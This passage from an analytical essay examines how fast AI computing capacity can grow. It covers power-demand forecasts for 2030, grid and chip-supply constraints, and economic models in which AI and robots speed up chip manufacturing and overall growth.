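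An 18-fold rise in 43 years is about 7% a year, far above the 0.8% growth of the world's population. The industry recruited a growing share of the people who could do the work, which can't continue forever. But the limit is probably distant. Suppose that a million people do such research now and that the industry could eventually employ 1% of the world's 3.6 billion workers. If the number of researchers grew 7% a year and the workforce grew 0.8%, the industry would reach that limit in about 60 years.

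Money could limit research sooner. One commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that if spending on chips stopped growing, chip companies' research budgets would stop growing too. If Bloom and colleagues are right, a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. Chips might then improve by much less than the 1.4-fold a year that Nesov assumed, which would make the slowdown worse.

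The same data also give a reason for optimism about growth. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of AI, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that the amount of computing a dollar could buy rose about a million-fold over the period. Compute per dollar therefore doubled 20 times, while research labor doubled only about four times. If AI systems could do the research, the extra chips would supply far more researchers than the next round of improvements required, and the size of the human population would no longer limit the number of researchers working on chips.

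## Forecasts to 2030 and the power they require

Companies can install AI chips only where they can get electricity, so most forecasts of computing capacity for 2030 are also forecasts of power demand. They range from about 100 GW to more than 400 GW for AI data centers. The range looks even wider when people compare forecasts of full-load power with forecasts of average power use.

### Capacity and average use

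Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result is the capacity needed to run every chip at full power at the same time.

Capacity has grown since then. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future with AI, gives the current growth rate as 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would have reached about 54 GW by the end of September 2026. An estimate based on memory supply is slightly lower. According to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, analysts think there is enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. That would bring the total to about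 49 GW, so around 50 GW seems reasonable.

Data centers use less power on average than their capacity because chips wait for data, demand varies during the day, and owners fill new buildings gradually. Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, says the data centers it supplies use 60% of their capacity on average, while experts Epoch AI consulted put the figure at 40–50%. At 60%, each gigawatt of capacity uses 0.6 × 8,760 hours, or about 5.3 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year.

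### Epoch AI's four constraints

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether the compute used to train the largest AI models could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest training run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Available in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
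|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

To work out how much power a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW with all their supporting equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

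27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

which the study rounds to 6 GW.

Epoch AI estimated the capacity of US data centers at about 40 GW and expected it to grow 15% a year, to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, it could use about 8 GW. The margin over the required 6 GW was small, so Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second.

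The 30 GW for AI was the difference between two larger, uncertain numbers, so it was sensitive to errors in either one. If total capacity grew 10% a year, about 11 GW would be left for AI, compared with almost 60 GW if it grew 20%.

For chips, the study looked at manufacturers' plans to expand packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and assumed that one company could use only 10–40% of the supply for a training run. Its central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

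The data estimate began with the roughly 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web. Epoch AI expected this to grow by half by 2030, and thought images, audio and video might triple the usable total. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, with six operations per parameter for each token. Training on D tokens then takes

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D² FLOP

or about 5 × 10^28 for 400 trillion tokens, close to the low end of the study's range. Ten times as much data would support a run 100 times as large.

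Latency limits how fast training can go even with unlimited chips. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data layer by layer, and then corrections pass back through the layers in reverse order. Each layer has to wait for the one before it, so a step takes some minimum time t. With D tokens in total and B tokens in each batch, training takes at least

(D/B) × t

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but with diminishing returns beyond a critical size. Larger models also need more layers and more data. Epoch AI called the resulting limit the "latency wall" and estimated that it was at least 15 times the size of the expected training run.

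### How the 2024 forecast has held up

Epoch AI's forecast for power was too low. Epoch AI expected AI data centers to grow 47% a year, from 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in the United States in 2030. At that rate, they would have reached 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. By then, worldwide purchases of AI chips had reached about 30 GW, and the United States had perhaps 70% of those chips, or 21 GW.

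That count includes chips not yet installed, but even allowing for a six-month delay, about 13 GW would have been running in the United States, twice the predicted amount. Worldwide capacity is now around 50 GW, so the United States has probably passed the 30 GW forecast for 2030 four years early.

The study's assumption that total data center capacity would grow 15% a year looks better. Data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used 50% more, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The larger error was probably in the share of growth expected to go to AI. Epoch AI had warned that companies might give AI a larger share if it proved more profitable.

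The predicted order of the constraints was also wrong for the first two years, because packaging and then high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production. Epoch AI had named both as current limits but expected power to matter more by 2030, which may still prove correct.

The study was about what would be feasible, so the fairest test of its main forecast is the hardware available for training. Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 data center to pass a million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Llama 3.1's training used about 40% of its chips' rated speed. If Colossus 2 did the same with 8-bit arithmetic for 100 days, it could perform

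10^6 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^27 FLOP

Fourfold growth a year from Llama 3.1 would give only about 10^27 FLOP in late 2026, so the largest site is ahead of the trend. For a run of the same length to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030, the largest site would have to become 29 times as fast, or 2.3 times as fast each year. The record has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, so the forecast looks more achievable now than it did then, although a lab may prefer to use its largest site to serve customers or run many smaller experiments.

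### Extending the trend in supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues made their forecast by extending the trends in their data on AI supercomputers. In the leading systems, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Power needs and costs both doubled every year.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Leading system, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 2 million |
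| 16-bit FLOP/s | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 9 GW |

Pilz and colleagues thought companies could probably get the chips and the money. The cost looks less daunting now that Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion this year. The researchers saw power as the main constraint, because 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial facility uses nearly that much.

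The largest systems have so far grown faster than this trend. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from 200,000 H100s in March 2025 would give about 680,000 H100-equivalents in July 2026. If Colossus 2 has a million that month, it would be about five months ahead of the trend.

The 9 GW figure is higher than Epoch AI's 6 GW mainly because Epoch AI calculated the power for a particular training run and assumed that longer training would spread the work over more time, while Pilz and colleagues directly extended the trend in the systems' power.

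Finding 9 GW at one site is much harder than finding it across the country, so companies may train a model at several sites at once. Epoch AI estimated that data links between sites could support runs of 3 × 10^29 FLOP or more if the links' capacity kept growing. A limit on the size of one site would then complicate training but not prevent it.

### Scenarios with hundreds of gigawatts

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, forecast that the world would have 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031 builds on that forecast but expects slower growth, to about 370 GW by 2031. It says the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work also points to somewhat slower growth, so 435 GW is best read as an earlier estimate that the project no longer fully supports.

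Europe 2031 forecasts that supply bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography, will slow growth from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. At that final rate, its forecast of 370 GW for 2031 implies about 300 GW in 2030. As a check, it adapts Dylan Patel's EUV estimate and finds that the world's EUV machines could make 780–870 GW of AI chips from 2026 through 2031 if they made nothing else. If half of that capacity went to AI, they would make 390–430 GW, slightly more than the forecast.

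This check shows that the forecast is possible but gives little reason to expect it, because memory could run short first. If memory limits additions to 25 GW a year through 2027, capacity will be about 80 GW at the end of that year. Reaching 300 GW by the end of 2030 would then require adding 73 GW a year, and reaching 435 GW would require adding 118 GW a year. Memory makers would have to expand very quickly after 2027, or AI chips would have to use less memory per gigawatt.

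### The IEA's projection

The IEA models the whole energy system, including power plants, grids and government policy. Its latest projection for data centers comes from *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of the World Energy Outlook that it published on 19 November. The scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will meet all their pledges (Evans 2026, *IEA*).

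In the scenario, data centers use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA put their use at 485 TWh in 2025 and, in its spring report, projected 950 TWh for 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase in the November projection, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The additional average load from AI is therefore

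0.75 × (1,000 − 485) TWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 44 GW

The total for 2030 includes what AI already used in 2025. All data centers used around 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. If three quarters of that increase also came from AI, and AI's use grew 50%, AI used about 158 TWh in 2025, or 18 GW on average. This may be too high, since many of the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025 had not been running for most of the year. Adding the 44 GW increase to this 18 GW gives an average AI load of about 62 GW in 2030.

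### How far the forecasts disagree

The 62 GW figure is average use, while the AI Futures Project's 435 GW is capacity. An average of 62 GW requires about 103 GW of capacity at a load factor of 60%, or 155 GW at 40%, so the two figures differ by a factor of about three or four rather than seven. Load factors cannot explain the remaining difference, because 435 GW of data centers would use an average of 62 GW only if they ran at 14% of capacity.

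The forecasts imply very different levels of spending. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data center at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips. The table below is based on assumed values of $45,000 per kilowatt, $1 trillion of AI spending in 2026, and a 1.34-fold annual improvement in computing per watt, the rate that Pilz and colleagues found. The last row extends the recent 2.5-fold growth in AI compute.

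| Forecast | AI capacity in 2030 | Average use at 60% | Compared with all electricity used in 2025 | Growth in compute per year | Change in spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | about 100 GW | 62 GW | 2% | 1.7-fold | falls |
| Europe 2031 | about 300 GW | 180 GW | 6% | 2.1-fold | +46% |
| AI Futures Project | 435 GW | 260 GW | 8% | 2.3-fold | +68% |
| Current trend | 690 GW | 410 GW | 13% | 2.5-fold | +97% |

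The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI would add about 2,100 TWh to annual use by 2030, as much as the IEA expects total demand to grow in 2026 and 2027 combined. AI would therefore need a large part of the growth in electricity supply for the rest of the decade.

The IEA's projection is probably too low. In its spring report, the agency estimated that data center investment would total $3.9 trillion from 2026 through 2030. Companies' expected capital expenditure for 2026 and 2027 is more than half of that total, so spending would have to fall sharply afterward for the estimate to hold. Some of that expenditure pays for other things, such as warehouses, but not enough to change this conclusion.

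The IEA also expected AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use in five years. That is growth of 25% a year, half the rate in 2025. The agency attributes the expected slowdown partly to shortages of memory and electrical equipment, and says growth could be faster after 2030.

The AI Futures Project's figure, by contrast, seems too high because it requires spending to keep growing at almost the current 70% a year until 2030, when it would reach about $8 trillion. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, capacity would reach about 140 GW. A total between 140 and 300 GW therefore seems more likely than either the IEA's figure or the AI Futures Project's.

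Even on the IEA's path, computing capacity would grow faster than the original claim about transistors. If average power use rises 28% a year and computing per watt rises 34%, computing capacity grows about 72% a year, or tenfold in 4.3 years. If efficiency improves by only 13% a year, the gain promised for TSMC's next process, tenfold growth takes a little over six years.

### Waiting for the grid

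National totals overstate the power available to a new data center. US power plants had a capacity of about 1,200 GW in 2023 and produced an average of 477 GW, according to Epoch AI. Some of the difference is solar and wind capacity that cannot produce power on demand, and some is needed for hours of very high demand. The lines and transformers near a site may also be unable to carry another gigawatt.

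The IEA reports that developers in many places wait five to ten years for a grid connection. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines around five. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion, which would pay for about 2 GW of advanced AI data centers.

More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in grid queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). That figure includes power plants and storage as well as data centers, so it does not measure AI demand. A better indication is that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, about Britain's peak demand, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian's report on the November outlook. In some of the main data center markets, planned projects would need more power than the area's current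 peak demand, though developers will not build all of them.

Many US developers plan to generate their own electricity from natural gas. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power for data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. By spring, about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building. A data center without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns, and AI servers can change their load by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Developers therefore have to install 30–70% more generating capacity than the data center needs. Turbines are also scarce. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and a turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2031.

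Flexible connections could help sooner. A grid operator lets a data center connect early if it agrees to use less grid power when supply is tight. At those times, the data center can run on batteries or generators, or postpone work such as training. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the waiting projects. It also expects data centers to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, which would smooth sudden changes in load and cover short periods of tight supply.

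Nuclear power will contribute little new capacity before 2030. Data center companies had agreements covering 45 GW of small modular reactors by the end of 2025, but the IEA expects the first to start operating only around 2030. That leaves gas, renewables and existing plants to supply most of this decade's growth. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that natural gas is expected to supply around 60% of the electricity for large US data centers in 2030, and coal almost half for AI data centers in China.

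AI companies can afford to pay a lot for faster access to power. By the IEA's figures, an AI data center costs five to ten times as much as a nuclear plant with the same capacity. If a $50 billion data center stood idle for a year and its equipment lasted six years, the delay would waste about $8 billion, enough to build a gigawatt of nuclear capacity at the midpoint of that range. High prices can attract new suppliers of turbines and transformers, but their factories will take time to build. Power shortages are therefore more likely to delay AI data centers by a few years than to permanently limit their number.

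## Models in which AI speeds up chip production

Forecasts of chip supply usually assume that people will keep designing chips, building fabs and maintaining the machines. If AI could do that work, additional chips would run more AI, which could then make more chips. The chip industry's workforce would then grow with its own output instead of with the human population.

AI could enter this loop by doing research, so that each wafer yields more computing, and by doing the labor of building and running factories, with robots for the physical part. In their review of growth models that include AI, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

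### What changes when companies can manufacture workers

Economists often describe production with a function such as

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labor, and A is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas. If labor and ideas stay fixed, ten times as much capital only doubles output, because 10^0.3 is about 2. An economy therefore can't keep growing just by building more machines. In the long run, its growth rate is

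growth in L + (growth in A) / 0.7

Slow population growth limits both terms, because ideas come from people too. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, uses an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that US technology improves about 0.32 times as fast as research effort grows. If the number of researchers grew only as fast as the population, at 0.8% a year, technology would improve by 0.26% a year and output would grow by about 1.2%. Actual growth has been faster, partly because a growing share of people went into research.

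Now suppose companies can build AI systems and robots that do any job. They can then increase K and L together, and ten times as much of both gives ten times the output. If research effort also rises tenfold, A eventually rises by a factor of about 2.1 (10^0.32), so output rises about 21-fold. Because output grows by more than the inputs did, there is proportionally more to invest in the next round, and the growth rate rises.

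### Hanson's cautious estimate

The economist Robin Hanson assumed diminishing returns in his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The exponents in his production function are 0.25 for human labor, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for all other capital. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 70%. He also assumed that the population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years.

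As long as computers only assist people, world output in this model grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines become cheap enough to replace human workers, computers take over labor's exponent, which raises theirs to 0.27. The growth rate becomes

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 0.45

where 0.347 is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. At this rate the whole economy doubles every 18 months, as transistor output would if it grew tenfold every five years. If 5% of the weight stays with jobs that only humans can do, perhaps because customers want a human waiter, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months.

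The formula also makes it possible to see what happens if chips improve more slowly than Hanson assumed:

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Growth rate of output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 41% (Hanson's assumption) | 45% | 18 months |
| 30% (a recent estimate for AI chips) | 35% | 2 years |
| 13% (the efficiency gain planned for TSMC's next node) | 19% | 3.7 years |
| None | 4.3% | 16 years |

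In this model, nearly all of the acceleration in growth comes from chips getting cheaper, so if chip prices stopped falling, full automation would leave the growth rate about where it was before. The result is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2001, when computer prices had been falling quickly for decades.

### Davidson's account of history

In 2021 Tom Davidson examined the same possibility in a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate.

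Davidson argues mainly from history. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A feedback loop can explain this acceleration: new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, because people in richer countries started having fewer children. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily, by about 2% a year. AI could restore the loop if higher output led to more chips, and AI running on those chips produced more ideas.

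Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30%, if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Davidson also thought stagnation quite plausible, since slower population growth should mean slower growth in the number of researchers. Economists have generally been more skeptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The experts weren't asked to suppose that AI could replace workers, so their answers are weak evidence about what would happen if it did.

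### The price of an AI worker

Explosive growth doesn't require new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough. Let c be the cost of building an AI that does one person's work, and let s be the share of output that society saves and invests. With technology held constant and figures for the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They assume that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, about 10^15 FLOP/s, which would have cost around $15,000 in 2023. The condition then holds if society saves at least 20% of its output, as Western countries have often done.

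Newer figures make the condition easier to meet. OpenAI's ratio in 2025 was 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent, and each H100-equivalent requires about $50,000 of data center. With these figures, c is roughly $3,300, so a savings rate of 7% would be enough. But the ratio applies only to tasks that AI could already do, and the cost excludes robots for physical work.

The calculation also assumes that hardware prices stay constant however much people buy, which means chip factories must keep up with demand. The long-run growth this requires is fairly modest. If the economy grows 30% a year, the number of AI workers also has to grow 30% a year, about half the rate claimed for transistors. I made two estimates earlier of how fast AI compute could grow once AI has taken all the wafers it can get, 27% and 48% a year.

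Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in that number because governments might restrict AI and companies can't quickly increase some inputs, such as land and energy.

### Do these results depend on a fine balance?

Critics object that such models are extremely sensitive to diminishing returns. In these models, β is the exponent on everything companies can build, including AI workers. Without technological progress, output grows at a constant rate if β is exactly 1, but growth fades if β is slightly lower and accelerates without limit if it is slightly higher. Nobody can measure β precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

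In one of Hanson's variations of the model, technology improves with experience, so the more the world produces, the better it becomes at producing. Output doubles every 16 years when human labor has an exponent of 0.25, but every 13 months when that exponent is 0.241 and computers take over the difference. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. Hanson left this version out of the main estimate to avoid the suspicion that the dramatic results came from a peculiar feature of the model.

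Davidson replies that the fine balance is a problem for steady growth. Models of constant exponential growth usually require some parameter to take one exact value, and economists have struggled to explain why it should. Explosive growth only requires the parameter to exceed that value. Davidson discusses one model that avoids the problem, in which new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly. However, it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many real markets are becoming more concentrated.

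In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, if AI also does the research, growth accelerates when β + 0.32 is greater than 1, that is, when β is greater than 0.68. Land and minerals would have to account for almost a third of production to prevent this acceleration.

I think this answers the objection as critics usually put it. But it doesn't show that the real economy is above the threshold, because the 0.32 figure comes from decades of human research in a slowly growing economy. An economy that expanded research a thousandfold in a few years might use up the good ideas sooner, or have to wait for experiments.

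A more serious difficulty is that the production function above always lets enough of one input make up for a shortage of another. A fab with ten times as many engineers but no extra lithography machines would not make close to twice as many advanced chips. Aghion, Jones and Jones make the general point that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Finding out whether chipmaking has such an input requires evidence about factories, which growth theory doesn't provide.

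### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) looks at factories more directly. It describes three stages, which begin after AI has automated most office work.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, using cameras and microphones to advise each worker in real time and coordinate whole factories. Forethought estimates that the best manual workers are 2 to 6 times as productive as the average one, and that the best firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm. Former office workers could also double the supply of manual labor. Together these might raise physical output about tenfold, after which the physical capacity of the human workforce would limit further growth.

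Robots then replace the human workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double with current physical technology:

- US manufacturers produce about $1 of goods a year for every $2 of physical capital they use, so that capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night could do work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories would stretch this to one or two years, and cheap AI labor could then halve it.

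In the third stage, tiny machines build things atom by atom. Forethought thinks the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

Growth would accelerate between these stages as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and so on. After about six years, the number of robots would be doubling in less than a week and would be about 260,000 times the starting number. Reaching that growth rate would take about ten years if each step took five doublings, and about two years if each took one.

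These figures are very speculative, and Forethought labels its work a "rough research note". The first stage is the best supported, because large differences between workers and firms already exist. The estimate for robots leaves out much of what a factory buys, such as steel, electricity and chips. If the suppliers of these can't double their output in a year, robot factories can't either.

### Binder's estimate from industrial data

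Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, included the suppliers by using input-output tables, which list what each American industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of output. He added the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then replaced all human labor in his model with robots and data centers.

In a single industry, if $100 of equipment can make $60 of the same equipment in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the industry can grow by at most 60% a year. With hundreds of industries, the economy can sustain its fastest growth with the mix that lets all of them grow at the same rate with nothing left over. Binder (2026) concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

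*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series on the subject, gives the rates behind this conclusion. In its model of 398 industries, the economy could double in about 15 months if equipment is used for as many hours as it is now, or in 10 or 11 months if factories run around the clock. Making robots and AI free would raise the growth rate at current hours only from 0.56 to 0.61 a year, because most of the capital is in other things.

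The existing economy couldn't grow this fast immediately, since it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Binder uses energy production as a stand-in for the size of the economy because energy is essential and its production is slow to expand. With plausible construction delays and savings rates, energy production takes four to five years to double, then about half as long to double again. Even if people save only 30% of output and new capital takes a year to build, the first doubling takes less than seven years.

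The estimate is conservative in assuming no technological progress beyond the AI and robots themselves, but optimistic in assuming that a planner directs investment perfectly and that machines can already do every job.

### Are semiconductors the bottleneck?

In the online discussion of these estimates, one reader said that doubling advanced chip production every year with current technology might be the hardest part. Binder (posting as djbinder) replied that semiconductors are too small a share of physical capital to matter that much, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more at once. But Binder had not studied the question in detail and admitted that the bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector of the model.

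The reader was not persuaded that extra spending could expand such a complex industry quickly enough, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. The same reader still thought a fast industrial explosion was likely. Another reader pointed out that EUV lithography might be hard to expand even if production of older kinds of chips was not.

I think the skeptical reader has the better argument about Binder's method. The model assumes that doubling equipment and materials doubles output, so an industry with a small share of the capital can't slow the economy much. Yet the EUV machines needed to make a data center's chips cost only about 2% as much as the data center, and nobody can make the chips without them. Binder's model of the transition has just 71 sectors, too few to isolate chipmaking, let alone lithography.

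Both could be right about the timing. If one H100-equivalent could do the work of 15 people in every job, replacing the world's 3.6 billion workers would take 240 million H100-equivalents, about six times the current stock. Two more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would supply them, well before Binder's first doubling was complete. Later doublings are harder because Binder's maximum rates amount to growth of 75–120% a year, and the number of AI workers would have to grow equally fast. Unless software let each chip do more work, AI would have to make the chip industry expand about twice as fast as it otherwise could.

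### The case that AI would speed up fabs only a little

In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States doubts that AI would speed up chip production much. The engineer considers an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and expects output of advanced chips to grow 16.8–18.2% a year with it over the next two to three years, compared with 14% without it. The engineer is 70–80% confident about the bottlenecks to faster production but calls the growth figures a guess.

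A new process at first has a low yield, meaning that many of the chips it produces are faulty. Engineers run wafers through it, look for the causes, adjust the settings and try again. Raising the yield this way usually takes one to two years for the most advanced chips, and a single run can take months. One engineer doubts that simulations could replace these runs, because a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only in mass production.

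Faster analysis would help little. If each round of experiments takes three months in the fab and one month of analysis, analyzing ten times faster shortens the round by only 22%. AI could save more time by choosing better experiments, so that engineers needed fewer rounds, or by testing more variations at once. But the total gain from raising the share of working chips is limited. A fab where 70% of chips work could get a one-time increase of at most 43% in its output of working chips.

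**Fixed process times.** Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and AI can't speed up the chemistry. New equipment also has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman accepts that a step with a fixed duration could in principle limit growth, as pregnancy limits human population growth, but says he has found no good candidate in industry. Concrete's curing time is a poor candidate because a builder can pour the foundations of ten fabs in the same month.

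**Construction.** A fab takes 18 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, and the engineer thinks AI could save three to six months. Concrete hardens equally fast in both places, so the 20-month difference must come mostly from permits, skills and organization, some of which AI could improve.

Long construction times matter less for growth than they seem to. Suppose an economy that could otherwise grow at Binder's round-the-clock rate of 0.79 a year had to wait two years before any new capital became useful. Its growth rate g would satisfy

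g = 0.79 × e^(−2g)

which gives about 0.37, or a doubling every 22 months. Such a delay would more than halve the growth rate, and Hanson's model, in which companies can produce capital instantly, misses this effect. Still, 0.37 is far above 14% a year. Chipmakers grow more slowly than their construction times would allow because they choose to build only a few fabs at once.

Shulman gives the same explanation that Dylan Patel gave for ASML's caution, that expansion is risky and skilled workers are scarce. In 2023, TSMC expected AI's share of its revenue to rise from 6% to somewhere in the teens within five years, which Shulman thought was too low. TSMC has since been unable to meet demand. AI could supply the missing expertise by instructing ordinary workers, and an AI boom would make expansion less risky.

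The engineer's best point is about lithography machines. ASML's specialized suppliers can't expand quickly, and assembling and installing a machine takes seven to nine months. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. (The article also mistakenly gives 65 as a quarterly figure.) ASML's plan for about 110 machines in 2028 already covers a third of that increase, because customers are willing to pay. The plan would also increase the number of machines in use by about 25% a year, so high demand alone may expand advanced chipmaking faster than the engineer expects AI to.

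The engineer expects robots to raise a fab's output by less than 1%, since machines already do nearly everything except repairs. That seems right for existing fabs, but robots would be more useful for building new fabs and making parts at suppliers.

The engineer's conclusion is convincing over two to three years, because a fab that AI helped to plan from the first day would barely have opened by then. The argument is much weaker over ten years, when companies could build several rounds of fabs and more factories for lithography machines. It also leaves out better chip designs and more efficient software, which could increase the amount of AI without extra wafers.

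The engineer's figures have a small direct effect. If AI could no longer take a larger share of wafers and compute per wafer grew 30% a year, raising wafer growth from 14% to 18.2% a year would shorten the time needed for a tenfold increase in compute from 5.9 years to 5.4.

### Why the models give no dates

Dates from this literature have a poor record. Hanson's 2001 paper cites an earlier Hanson extrapolation of economic history, whose median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That has not happened. Davidson describes another curve that fits output since 10,000 BCE well but reaches infinity in 2047. Hanson stressed the uncertainty, and Davidson does not treat the curve as a forecast, but both examples show that a good fit to the past is weak evidence about timing.

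The mechanism-based models avoid this mistake because they don't predict when AI will be able to do all the work. Binder's four to five years begin when machines can do every job. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

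The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. In Hanson's model, growth depends mainly on how fast chips get cheaper. In Binder's, running factories around the clock speeds up growth far more than making AI and robots free would. The length of construction delays also matters a lot, but the exact cost of an AI worker matters little unless it is many times higher than expected.

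Long lead times would provide some warning if AI began to speed up chip production. Companies have to order lithography machines 12 to 18 months ahead and start building fabs years before the chips arrive, so the change would appear in equipment orders and fab construction well before it appeared in the supply of compute.
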